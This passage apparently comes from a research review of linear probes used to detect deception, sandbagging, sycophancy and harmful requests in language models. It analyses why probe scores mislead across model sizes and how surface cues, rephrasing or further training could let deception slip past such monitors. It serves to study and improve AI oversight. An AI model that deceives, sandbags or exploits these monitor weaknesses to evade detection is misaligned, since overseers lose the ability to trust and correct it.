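Response length affects AUROC even without a filter. Suppose tokens in deceptive responses score on average 0.2 standard deviations higher than tokens in honest ones, with independent noise in each token. Averaging over *n* tokens divides the noise by √*n*, so the two classes are one standard deviation apart with 25 tokens (AUROC 0.76) and two apart with 100 (AUROC 0.92). A model that writes answers four times as long would look much easier to monitor, although each token provides the same evidence. In practice, the noise in neighbouring tokens is correlated, so the effect will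 be smaller.

### Six models argue for wrong answers

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) let each model write its own test responses and reported one of the steepest rises in probe accuracy with model size. They used four instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek 1.5B and 7B, which DeepSeek had made by training existing models further.

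The test material is based on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as business ethics, nutrition and marketing. The researchers reduced each question to two options. They had a language model score how much each question depends on factual recall and how easily someone could argue for each option, and they removed unsuitable questions. Each subject model then had to write a short, persuasive argument for one assigned option. The researchers allowed it to put persuasiveness above accuracy and told it not to mention the other option. An argument for the wrong option counts as deceptive, and one for the right option as non-deceptive.

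An evaluator model then checked whether each argument supported the assigned option, whether it referred to the other one, and whether its language was persuasive and formal. The researchers added this filter because the models differ much in how well they follow instructions. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression to each layer's activations at the last token.

The reported results vary with the place in the paper:

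| | Abstract | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama and Qwen, with DeepSeek variants | Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek only |
| Smallest models | Chance accuracy at 1.5B | Under 0.7 below 3B |
| Larger models without reasoning training | 70–80% above 7B | 0.8 at 7B and 14B |
| Reasoning models | Above 90% | 0.9 for DeepSeek 7B |

An earlier version of *Caught in the Act*, submitted to a 2025 conference, has the same discrepancies. The second row matters most because "chance" and "under 0.7" could be almost 20 points apart. The last row depends on a single model, because DeepSeek 1.5B belongs to the group below 3B.

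Part of this rise could come from the test. Boxo and colleagues classified 66.5% of the 1.5B Qwen model's responses as deceptive, against 79.2% at 14B, but they don't specify which responses these are percentages of. If half of all arguments defend the right option, at most half could correctly be classified as deceptive, so the figures make most sense as shares of the arguments that were supposed to be deceptive. On that reading, about a third of the small model's supposedly deceptive arguments failed to deceive, compared with about a fifth of the large model's.

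Suppose further that the labels are evenly balanced, that every argument for the right option is honest, and that no filter has removed anything. A perfect detector of actual deception gets all the honest items right. Among the items with a "deceptive" label, it agrees with the label only where the model really produced a deceptive argument. Its accuracy would be

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.665 = 83% for the 1.5B model

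0.5 + 0.5 × 0.792 = 90% for the 14B model

So two perfect detectors would differ by about 6 points because of the labels alone. For imperfect ones, let *b* be the rate at which a detector judges actual deception and actual honesty correctly, and *q* the share of "deceptive" items that deserve the label. Then

measured accuracy − 0.5 = *q* × (*b* − 0.5)

An accuracy of 80% on the 14B model corresponds to a *b* of 0.88. The same detector would score 75% on the 1.5B model's items. Failed deceptions could therefore explain about 5 points of the difference between the two models, but the full difference is at least 10 points, even with the more generous figure for small models. Failed deceptions couldn't reduce a good detector to chance, because the formula gives 50% only when *b* is 0.5 or no deception succeeds. They might further reduce the accuracy of the small model's probe because it trains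 on worse labels.

The assumption about the filter is the weakest one. If the evaluator removed exactly the failed deceptions, the ceiling would disappear and the class balance would shift instead. The paper's instruction-following comparison uses 400 arguments per model. With 200 of each kind, 133 deceptive ones would remain at 1.5B and 158 at 14B, and the majority-class baselines would be 60% and 56%. Some shift in this direction is likely, because larger models followed the instructions better and models did worse when they had to defend wrong answers. But the text doesn't give the class balance after filtering, so a reader can't tell whether an accuracy "under 0.7" is a useful result or close to the accuracy of always answering "non-deceptive".

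The probe may do poorly at 1.5B because the model often cannot identify the correct option, which seems at least as plausible as either of these explanations. The prompts for honest and deceptive arguments are identical except for the assigned option, so a model can register that it is defending the wrong option only if it can identify the right one. The described pipeline does not check whether it can. If the 1.5B model often cannot, the rise in probe performance with model size could occur without larger models representing deception more clearly.

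Kumar's small models show no such deficit. His probes could rely on the instruction to lie, since his prompts for honest and deceptive answers differ and the probes detected failed lies as well as real ones. Even the 1B model's prompt states that instruction plainly.

### Five models read the same lies

In a test from August 2026, five models read the same Llama-3.3-70B dialogues from Apollo Research's three released datasets, so the items, labels and class balance were identical for all five. The models were Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. The probes were logistic regressions fitted to each model's average activations over the response, at a layer 27.5% of the way through the network, the same relative depth that Apollo had used.

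Within the Llama family, AUROC still rose with model size when training and test dialogues came from the same dataset, from 0.863 at 1B to 0.908 at 3B and 0.936 at 8B. The 8B figure is for roleplaying and falls just short of the 0.94 minimum the researcher had set in advance. Neither compliance nor filtering can explain the rise, since the test items did not change. However, the effect is small, and so is the dataset, with only 84 honest roleplaying dialogues. Single train–test splits had given AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed, a wider range than the gap between the 1B and 8B models. The final figures are steadier because they come from five-fold cross-validation, which tests every dialogue once.

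On sandbagging, all five models had same-dataset AUROCs between 0.99 and 1.00. Because even the 1B model is nearly perfect, this test can't show any advantage for larger models. The probes may also be using some superficial feature of the multiple-choice responses, which would explain the high scores.

The probes did very badly on datasets other than the one they came from. Each model had three probes and each probe had two unfamiliar datasets, which makes 30 tests in total. The mean AUROC was 0.468, against 0.88 to 0.91 for the five models' averages on familiar data. Much of the shortfall below 0.5 comes from one combination. Probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging ranked the honest responses above the deceptive ones in every model:

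| Subject model | AUROC, roleplaying to sandbagging |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 |

The standard errors are at most 0.016, so chance does not explain these values. Excluding those five tests, the mean is 0.52, which is still no better than guessing. The values also show no consistent trend with model size. The largest Llama has the lowest value in its family, while the larger Gemma has a higher value than the smaller one.

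Comparing these figures with the 0.96 to 0.999 that Apollo reported for the 70B model does not show that deception probes transfer only in large models. Apollo trained its probe on pairs of instructions about simple facts, while these probes were trained on one deception dataset at a time, and nobody repeated that procedure on the 70B model. The numbers are unstable even for a single model. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports an AUROC of 0.606 for transfer from roleplaying to sandbagging on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.157 here, so choices unrelated to model size can evidently change this result by 0.45.

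### Reading a lie and telling one

Fixed text gives every model identical test items, but the labels describe what the 70B model did. A 1B model that processes the transcript is not deceiving anyone, and its activations may show only how well it recognises another model's deception. An operator who wants to monitor the small model's own lies needs to know how the probe performs on those. Fixed text is the right test if the operator wants the small model to screen a larger model's output.

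The text also isn't equally natural for every model. It was generated by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and an 8B Llama might predict it better than a 1B Llama or a Gemma would. Part of the rise from 0.863 to 0.936 could reflect this similarity to the model that generated the text.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial comparison of the two designs. Its main dataset, DolusChat, pairs truthful and deceptive replies to the same request, written in advance by humans or by leading commercial models. On this fixed text, probes on Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion all had AUROCs above 0.98. Scores tended to rise with model size, especially for Llama, but they were already too close to 1 to rise much. In *Caught in the Act*, by contrast,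 a 1.5B model is at or near chance. The two papers also use different kinds of lies. A DolusChat reply is deceptive because it conflicts with facts in the prompt, so a small model can detect the conflict without any world knowledge.

For the 8B and 70B Llama models, the researchers also elicited truthful and deceptive replies from the subject model itself and kept the pairs that a language-model judge accepted. They obtained an accepted pair for about 90% of the requests. The probes had their highest AUROC when both training and test replies came from the fixed set. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that replies from leading models give the probe a clearer signal because they are shorter and less affected by poor instruction-following. If so, using a model's own replies puts weak models at a disadvantage because of how they write. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the researchers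 also scaled the activations and regularised the probes differently in the two cases.

Probes did worst when trained on fixed text, which the subject model did not write, and tested on the model's own text. At settings that caught nearly all the lies, the 8B model's probe raised a false alarm on more than half of the truthful replies. Training on the model's own text and testing on fixed text hurt much more at 70B than at 8B. The effect of a mismatch between training and test sources can therefore change with the model, and a comparison across sizes will include that change along with any other differences. When both training and test replies were its own, the 70B model had about as few false alarms as on fixed text, up to a true positive rate of 90%.

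*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) addresses this problem. "Off-policy" text comes from somewhere other than the subject model. Kirch and colleagues tested probes for eight behaviours, and the deception probes lost the most AUROC when the subject matter of the data changed.

Using text that the models wrote themselves doesn't guarantee transfer, however. Hopkins and colleagues trained their detectors on lies that open-weight models had generated, because they suspected that borrowed text had caused earlier failures. The detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lies but only 0.70 to 0.75 on unfamiliar ones. The detectors were fine-tuned language models asked whether a transcript contains a lie, so these figures are not directly comparable with those of linear probes. Still, they make it unlikely that the borrowed responses were the only reason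 for the 0.468 in the five-model test.

Own text supports the monitor claim better than fixed text does, provided that the responses resemble those in deployment and the report gives the class balance, the share of failed lies and the number of responses the filter removed for each model. Neither design alone can support the representation claim. With own text, a higher score may reflect a clearer representation or a cleaner set of lies, and with fixed text it may reflect better reading. To separate these explanations, researchers need to have models read each other's responses as well as their own, or reweight the items so that the sets match.

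## What the text alone already reveals

When each model writes its own test responses, one model's lies may be easier to spot from their wording than another's. A probe may then score higher on that model because of the wording alone. Researchers check for this with a text-only baseline, a classifier that predicts the same labels from the text without using the model's activations.

### Reading the words without the activations

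The simplest text-only baselines count words. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) turns each text into a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. Each number reflects how often the word occurs in the text, scaled up for words rare in the dataset and down for words that occur in most texts. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word, as a probe learns one weight per activation.

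How much a probe seems to add depends on the choice of baseline. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The data came from XSTest, a set of prompts in which the same alarming words occur in safe and unsafe requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. On types of prompt absent from the training data, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931. Prompt length alone gave 0.508, single words gave 0.679, and sequences of three to five characters gave 0.728. The probes' advantage therefore seems about 0.05 larger against single words than against character sequences.

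A language model can serve as a stronger baseline than a word counter because it can use factual knowledge and follow an argument. The researcher gives it the transcript and asks how likely the response is to be deceptive. GPT-4o, used this way, did about as well as Apollo Research's probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the wider record as mixed. Probes have matched or beaten text-reading monitors on several tasks, but an AI agent that audits models for alignment problems did no better with access to a model's internals.

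Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) make the advantage over text the yardstick in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*. A black-box monitor reads only the text, while a white-box monitor also uses the activations. In the form that Kumar uses,

black-to-white boost = AUROC of the probe − AUROC of the text-only baseline

Kumar cites their work for the view that the advantage over text-only classifiers has so far been modest.

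The boost from the text alone can reverse a comparison between two models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports probes and TF-IDF baselines for sycophantic responses, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The baseline's AUROC was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.97 for Gemma-3-12B on factual questions, and 0.84 and 0.91 on matters of opinion. The probes beat these baselines by 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama and by 0.01 to 0.03 on Gemma. On factual questions, Gemma's probe therefore scored at least 0.98 and Llama's at most 0.96. But the gap between the baselines is 0.09, at least as large as the gap between the probes, so the more conspicuous wording of Gemma's responses could account for the whole difference.

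Gemma's probe could add at most 0.03 to its baseline of 0.97, whereas Llama's could add up to 0.12. Gemma's smaller boost therefore doesn't show that it represents sycophancy less clearly. The raw gain in accuracy over the majority-class baseline is also limited by how high that baseline is.

When every model is given the same text, the text-only baseline is the same for all of them and cancels out of the comparison. If two probes score 0.95 and 0.85 and the baseline is 0.80, their boosts are 0.15 and 0.05, and the difference is still 0.10. The baseline shows how much each probe improves on the text alone, but it cannot explain the gap between the probes. That gap could still come from wording, since one model's activations may record the same telltale phrases more clearly than another's.

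### A rising boost with a flat probe

Kumar reports a boost that grows with model size. He built three datasets for each of the four Gemma 3 models, with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive responses in each. One contains role-played deception, and another contains answers that contradict the model's estimated beliefs. The boost comes from the third, in which each model answered factual questions once when instructed to lie and once when instructed to be honest. He trained on 60% of the items, validated on 20% and tested on the remaining 20%. The probe and the baseline were both logistic regressions, the probe on activations at the last token of the response and the baseline on TF-IDF features.

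Each text-only score in the table is the probe's AUROC minus the reported boost. The last two columns show the boost recalculated with text-only scores below 0.5 adjusted. The first column raises them to 0.5, and the second reflects them about 0.5, so that 0.478 becomes 0.522.

| Subject model | Probe AUROC | Reported boost | Text-only AUROC | Boost, baseline floored | Boost, baseline reflected |
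|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.999 | 0.442 | 0.557 | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.446 | 0.552 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.999 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.499 | 0.485 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.522 | 0.478 | 0.500 | 0.478 |

Almost all of the rise from 0.442 to 0.522 comes from the baseline, whose AUROC is 0.079 lower at 27B than at 1B. Kumar takes the rise as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways increasingly distinct from surface features of the text, but the probe's AUROC is only 0.001 higher at 27B. It could not have risen much, because the probe was already almost perfect on the smallest model.

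In a note to his results, Kumar concedes that a baseline below 0.5 inflates the boost mechanically. At 27B, the inflation is 0.022, about a quarter of the total rise. Flooring the baseline at 0.5 removes the inflation and leaves a rise of 0.058, which comes from the baseline's fall towards 0.5. Reflecting the baseline around 0.5 instead leaves 0.036.

Flooring is the fairer correction for a monitor that will be deployed. Reflection reverses the classifier's ranking after the test has shown it to be wrong, which an operator would not have known. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* makes the same point about forecasts that did well on training data but worse than chance on test data. A forecaster may reverse such predictions only if the training data already show the need to.

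The fall in the baseline could also be partly noise. An AUROC near 0.5 on 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses has a standard error of about 0.029, so the baselines for the two larger models are within one standard error of chance. The difference between the baselines for the smallest and largest models is about 1.9 standard errors if the errors are independent, but they may not be, because all four models answered the same questions.

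If the fall is real, word counts separate larger models' honest answers from their deceptive ones less well, perhaps because larger models write lies that look more like their honest answers. That would be a finding about how the models write. A probe whose AUROC stays at about 1 across model sizes gives no evidence that larger models' internal representations differ from those of smaller ones.

### How a baseline can fall below chance

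Random error can explain scores of 0.486 and 0.478, but they could also have a systematic cause, because every question in Kumar's dataset appears once with each label. For example, the honest and deceptive answers to a question about the pigment in plants both tend to mention plants and sunlight. If the honest answer is in the training set and the deceptive one is in the test set, the classifier learns to associate those words with honesty and ranks the deceptive answer as too honest.

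If Kumar assigned responses to the training and test sets individually, about 60% of the test responses would have the other answer to the same question, with the opposite label, in the training set. The group sizes in another of his analyses suggest that he did. He divides the 4B model's 400 test items into 241 from questions on which the model really lied and 159 from the rest. For the 27B model, the groups contain 247 and 153. If both answers to a question were always in the same set, all these numbers would be even. This evidence is only circumstantial, and Kumar does not name split pairs as the cause of the low baselines.

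The same thing can happen without exact pairs. Some truth probes on Llama-2-13B had accuracies below 50% on a dataset of 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated versions, split into 80% for training and 20% for testing. This was probably because the dataset as a whole was balanced, so any chance association in the training set left the opposite association in the test set. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If the training set happens to contain all five true ones and three false ones, both remaining statements are false. A probe that has learned to associate "India" with truth gets both wrong.

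In the extreme case, accuracy falls to 0%. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, construct an example from brain imaging. A researcher measures conditions A and B once in each of four runs, but the signal is always 10 for the first measurement and 20 for the second, whatever the condition. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, so both conditions have a mean of 15. If she holds out a run in which A came first, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the other three, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. In the held-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, and the classifier gets both wrong. The same happens when any other run is held out, even though the classes are balanced.

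Class balance can produce a similar effect when researchers hold out one item at a time. Removing a positive item leaves slightly fewer positives in the training set, which lowers the classifier's predicted probability for that item. Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, found that this gave logistic regression a mean AUROC of 0.23 on random data. The effect vanished when every training set had the same class balance. Kumar kept the class balance equal across his splits, so this is unlikely to explain his baselines.

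If split pairs did lower the baseline, they probably lowered it for all four models, including the two with scores above 0.5. Neither flooring nor reflection would correct that, but repeating the analysis with both answers to each question on the same side of the split would. The boosts would then probably be smaller, and their trend with model size might change. The probe's score would change less, because its signal is evidently strong enough to outweigh any misleading association with the question.

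### Cues that the baseline cannot see

Text-only scores this close to 0.5 imply that the input to Kumar's baseline did not include the instructions. One instruction asks for an honest answer and the other for a false one, so a word-count classifier given the instructions would separate the two classes perfectly. The boost would then be about zero for all four models.

The probe has access to the instructions because the activations at the last token of a response depend on everything before it, including the system prompt. Kumar tried to limit this influence by excluding the first 30% of the layers when choosing the best one. But later layers build on the output of earlier ones, so the information can still reach them. In all four models, the probes already had AUROCs above 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers.

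The probes distinguish real and failed lies from honest responses equally well, which supports this explanation. Failed lies contain the correct answer, so a probe that detected false answers would score them about the same as honest responses, and its AUROC on them would be close to 0.5. Kumar thinks the equal scores make it more likely that the probes recognise the prompt, although he does not rule out that they detect an intention to deceive.

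The same probe's boost would vary widely with the baseline. Suppose all the honest answers are correct and Kumar's check identified the real lies accurately. A fact-checker who reads only the responses and knows every correct answer would then flag 61.6% of the 27B model's "deceptive" responses and none of the honest ones, for an AUROC of 0.616 + 0.384 / 2, or 0.81. The 27B probe's boost would be 0.52 over the word counter, 0.19 over the fact-checker, and zero over a classifier that reads the instructions. A well-informed reader could therefore find many of the lies from the text alone, even though the probe's boost over the word counter is 0.52.

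A text-only baseline has to receive every cue that the probe can use, including the system prompt and the user's request. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) follows this rule for probes that predict whether a safety classifier agrees with the judgement of the organisation deploying it. The TF-IDF baseline receives the same full prompt and response as the safety classifier, and the same labels, data splits and random seeds as the probe. If the probe still does better, the reason cannot be that the baseline received less text.

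Researchers can also remove a suspected cue and test the probe again. One audit did this with a probe for whether a model believes that someone is monitoring it. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the auditor deleted a single tag from the prompt, while deleting a random passage of the same length made almost no difference. This test would not work on Kumar's main dataset, because deleting the instruction would also remove the model's reason to lie. Researchers would instead need a dataset in which the same instruction sometimes leads to a lie and sometimes doesn't.

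### Probes for harmful requests

The strongest evidence that probes rely on surface patterns comes from work on harmful requests. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate malicious prompts from ordinary instructions and questions. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100% on the same task, and usually above 95%.

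Wang and colleagues changed the prompts to test whether the two classifiers use the same cues, since similar accuracy does not prove that they do. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar, for example by turning a request for bomb-making instructions into one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased harmless versions from two of the datasets, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the phrasing had evidently triggered most of the false alarms. Individual words mattered too, since the probes flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts, which contain alarming vocabulary.

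These surface patterns did not carry over to other datasets. The table shows probes trained on malicious prompts from the BeaverTailsEval dataset and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The two test sets from other datasets are HarmBench, with only malicious prompts, and Dolly, with only harmless ones.

| Subject model | Accuracy, familiar data | HarmBench prompts flagged | Dolly prompts flagged | Balanced accuracy, unfamiliar data |
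|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.6% | 29.5% | 15.4% | 57.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0% | 16.5% | 20.8% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 29.0% | 14.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 13.0% | 14.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.2% | 10.5% | 18.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.6% | 30.5% | 16.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.6% | 21.0% | 12.4% | 54.3% |

For three of the seven models, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the malicious ones. The accuracies on familiar data do not predict this, or the differences between model sizes on unfamiliar data. Those differences follow no common pattern. The larger Gemma and Llama models do worse than the smaller ones, while among the Qwen models the middle-sized one does best. A different threshold might have raised the balanced accuracies, so these figures alone do not show that the probes had lost all ability to rank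 the prompts.

The failures also don't show that the models lack a concept of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. In the probes' training data, phrasing and content both predicted the label, and nothing favoured content over phrasing. Neither a poor probe score nor a near-perfect one therefore gives the representation claim much support, since a probe can score poorly even when the model represents harm well, and can score near-perfectly from phrasing alone.

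Better training data can reduce the problem. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, where alarming words are a poor guide to the label, and they beat the best text-only baseline by 0.15 to 0.20. He then tested them on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. The text-only baseline had an AUROC of 0.640. The probes scored 0.669 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.747 on the 7B Qwen model, 0.702 on the 14B and 0.840 on the 32B, so their advantage over the baseline ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. They did best on the largest model, but they did better on the 7B Qwen model, a version specialised in mathematics, than on the 14B one.

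At their default threshold, these probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of a set of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to whether a prompt looks harmful.

Text-only baselines have trouble with unfamiliar wording as well. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF does well on some safety benchmarks, especially when the same distinctive keywords appear in the training and test data. It does much worse when the researchers withhold those keywords from training or match the vocabulary of the two classes. A probe and a text-only baseline that score the same on familiar data may therefore score differently on new wording, so both need to be tested on it.

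### When surface cues are enough

A monitor that relies on surface cues can still be useful where those cues persist. Kumar suggests, for example, that his probes could flag a model working under deceptive instructions even when its answer is correct.

The operator still has to decide whether she needs activations for this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives efficiency as one of its main arguments for probes. Efficiency is a good reason to prefer a probe to a language-model judge of similar accuracy, but a weak reason to prefer one to a word counter, which also takes little compute and works on models whose activations the operator cannot access.

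Surface cues may also change after deployment. A user who wants to avoid detection can rephrase a request, and Kumar's probes lost much of their accuracy when only the models' writing style changed. An operator who relies on such cues therefore needs to keep testing the monitor on recent traffic. If a monitor works better on one model than on another only because the first uses a telltale phrase when it lies, further training could remove the phrase and erase the difference.

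## Wider models and the freedom to fit

Because a linear probe has one weight per activation, a probe on Gemma 3 27B has 4.7 times as many weights as one on Gemma 3 1B. If both train on the same examples, the larger model's probe could score higher for that reason alone.

### How many labellings a probe can fit

Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem of 1965 measures this freedom. Take *N* training items and label each one "deceptive" or "honest" by tossing a coin. A linear probe can fit the result perfectly if some flat boundary puts all the deceptive items on one side and all the honest ones on the other. The theorem counts the labellings for which such a boundary exists. It assumes that the items are in general position, which means that they have no exact alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane. For activations of width *d*,

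share of labellings the probe can fit = probability of at most *d* heads in *N* − 1 fair coin tosses

With four points in a plane, *d* is 2 and there are three tosses. The probability of at most two heads is 7/8, so a straight line can separate 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points form a square, the two exceptions are those that give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

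With 3,000 training items, there are 2,999 tosses, which produce about 1,500 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 27. The number of heads can never exceed 5,376, so a probe on the 27B model can fit every labelling. A result of 1,152 heads or fewer would be almost 13 standard deviations below the average, so a probe on the 1B model can fit fewer than one labelling in 10^36.

| Subject model | Width | Fits every labelling of up to | Fits half of all labellings of |
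|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 1,153 items | 2,306 items |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 2,561 items | 5,122 items |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 3,841 items | 7,682 items |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 5,377 items | 10,754 items |

Safety researchers often train probes on fewer than 3,000 items, and then the contrast between smaller and larger models disappears. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) trained its deception probes on 306 pairs of texts. With one activation vector per text, a probe on any of the four Gemma models could fit every possible labelling of a set that small. Kumar trained on 1,200 items. The 1B probe can fit nearly every labelling of them, and the other three probes can fit all, so he could not learn anything about any of the four models from a perfect score on the training data.

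### Why a perfect fit guarantees nothing on new items

The theorem applies only to the training items. A probe that fits 3,000 coin tosses perfectly will still be right only half the time on new tosses, because the old tosses carry no information about the new ones.

When a probe has more weights than training items, infinitely many boundaries can fit the training data equally well, and the fitting procedure determines which one the probe uses. Good results on held-out items may not show which boundary is right. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), two probes were perfect on held-out examples in which the model answered truthfully as expected, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of other trials. In the truthful examples, the true answer always matched the answer that the task prescribed, so the data could not distinguish a probe for one from a probe for the other.

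Regularisation limits how closely a probe can fit its training data. The usual version adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so large weights are worthwhile only if they reduce the error enough. The same penalty is weaker in a wider model. If every activation is rescaled to a variance of 1, the squared length of an activation vector *h* is about *d*, the model's width. The smallest weights that raise one item's score by 1 are *w* = *h* / |*h*|², and the sum of their squares is about 1/*d*. Memorising an isolated item therefore adds about 1/1,152 to the sum of squared weights on the 1B model and 1/5,376 on the 27B model. At either width, fitting a pattern that many items share adds little penalty for the error it removes, because one set of weights works for all of them.

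It is therefore better to choose the penalty for each model by cross-validation within the training data. Kumar did this, trying values of *C* (the inverse of the penalty's strength) from 0.01 to 10. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed *C* at 1 for their main results because they had only a handful of positive examples and could not set any aside for validation. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced Apollo Research's deception probe with a penalty of 10, which corresponds to a *C* of 0.1. More training data also helps, because it improves the estimate of any shared pattern and makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual items.

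### Shuffled labels

The simplest control is to shuffle the training labels, refit the probe and test it on held-out items. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for 13 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. Its probes sorted the state of the evidence available to the model into three classes. With real labels, accuracy ranged from 0.69 on the smallest model to 0.91 on two of the larger ones. With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed between 0.326 and 0.341, close to the one third expected from guessing.

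The shuffled-label control is useful, but it does not measure the effect of width. A probe trained on shuffled labels learns nothing that applies to new items, so its expected accuracy on them is at chance whether it has a thousand weights or five thousand. Subtracting the control therefore lowers every model's score by nearly the same amount, and the gap of 0.22 between the smallest and the best models remains. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the control a narrower purpose, which is to test whether the score depends on the match between labels and activations rather than on label balance or the fitting procedure alone. To see the effect of width, a researcher would have to look at accuracy on the shuffled training items. If the 27B probe fits them perfectly and the 1B probe doesn't, the penalty has left the two probes with different amounts of freedom to fit.

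A single shuffle can also mislead. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained a sentiment probe on Gemma 3 1B with 144 prompts and tested it on 48. At layer 3, the probe's accuracy was 1.000, which was 0.73 higher than the shuffled control's, so the control must have been right on only about 27% of a balanced test set. The prompts were built from fixed templates, so one accidental association can make the control misclassify many test items at once. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten permutations and three model seeds, and its control for a two-class task averaged between 0.498 and 0.502.

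The shuffled control did not reveal that Leung's first task could be solved without any processing by the model. His probe was already perfect on the input embeddings, because positive adjectives have similar vectors. When he made the label depend on the combination of an adjective and a negation ("not terrible" counts as positive), accuracy started at 0.500 and reached 1.000 only at layer 8.

Another control replaces the fitted direction with a random one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions had AUROCs near 0.5 at every layer of six models. Their average is uninformative, since a direction and its reverse are equally likely and their AUROCs add up to 1. However, the narrow spread around 0.5 shows that an arbitrary direction seldom separates test prompts from ordinary ones. Because random directions are not fitted to data, this control cannot show what a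 probe gains from having more weights to fit.

### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control task that a probe can learn. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. A probe can predict these tags correctly on new sentences only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

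| Activations and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1, linear probe | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1, probe with a hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear probe | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network, linear probe | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer memorises far more. Cutting that layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the probe's control accuracy to 80.6% and reduced its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular method that disables random inputs and units during training, did not help this probe.

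Comparing the two ELMo layers is more relevant to comparing models. Layer 1 has higher accuracy, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. The layers have the same width, so the number of probe weights cannot explain the difference in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from layer 1. Selectivity therefore depends on what the activations contain as well as on the probe's freedom to fit. A larger model could have lower selectivity simply because its activations better distinguish individual words, topics or questions.

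Critics made related points soon afterwards. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task ignores context. The task treats "love" as always a noun or always a verb, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation, which does not resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74% on a control task. By the selectivity measure, it would be the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The paper explains that random labels don't guarantee that control accuracy comes from the probe alone.

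Applying the method to whole responses requires assigning the random labels to something other than words that also recurs. Words recur in the test set, but a response usually occurs only once, so giving each response its own random label is equivalent to shuffling the labels, and held-out accuracy is at chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes control tasks as random labels for inputs and omits the recurring element that makes them learnable.

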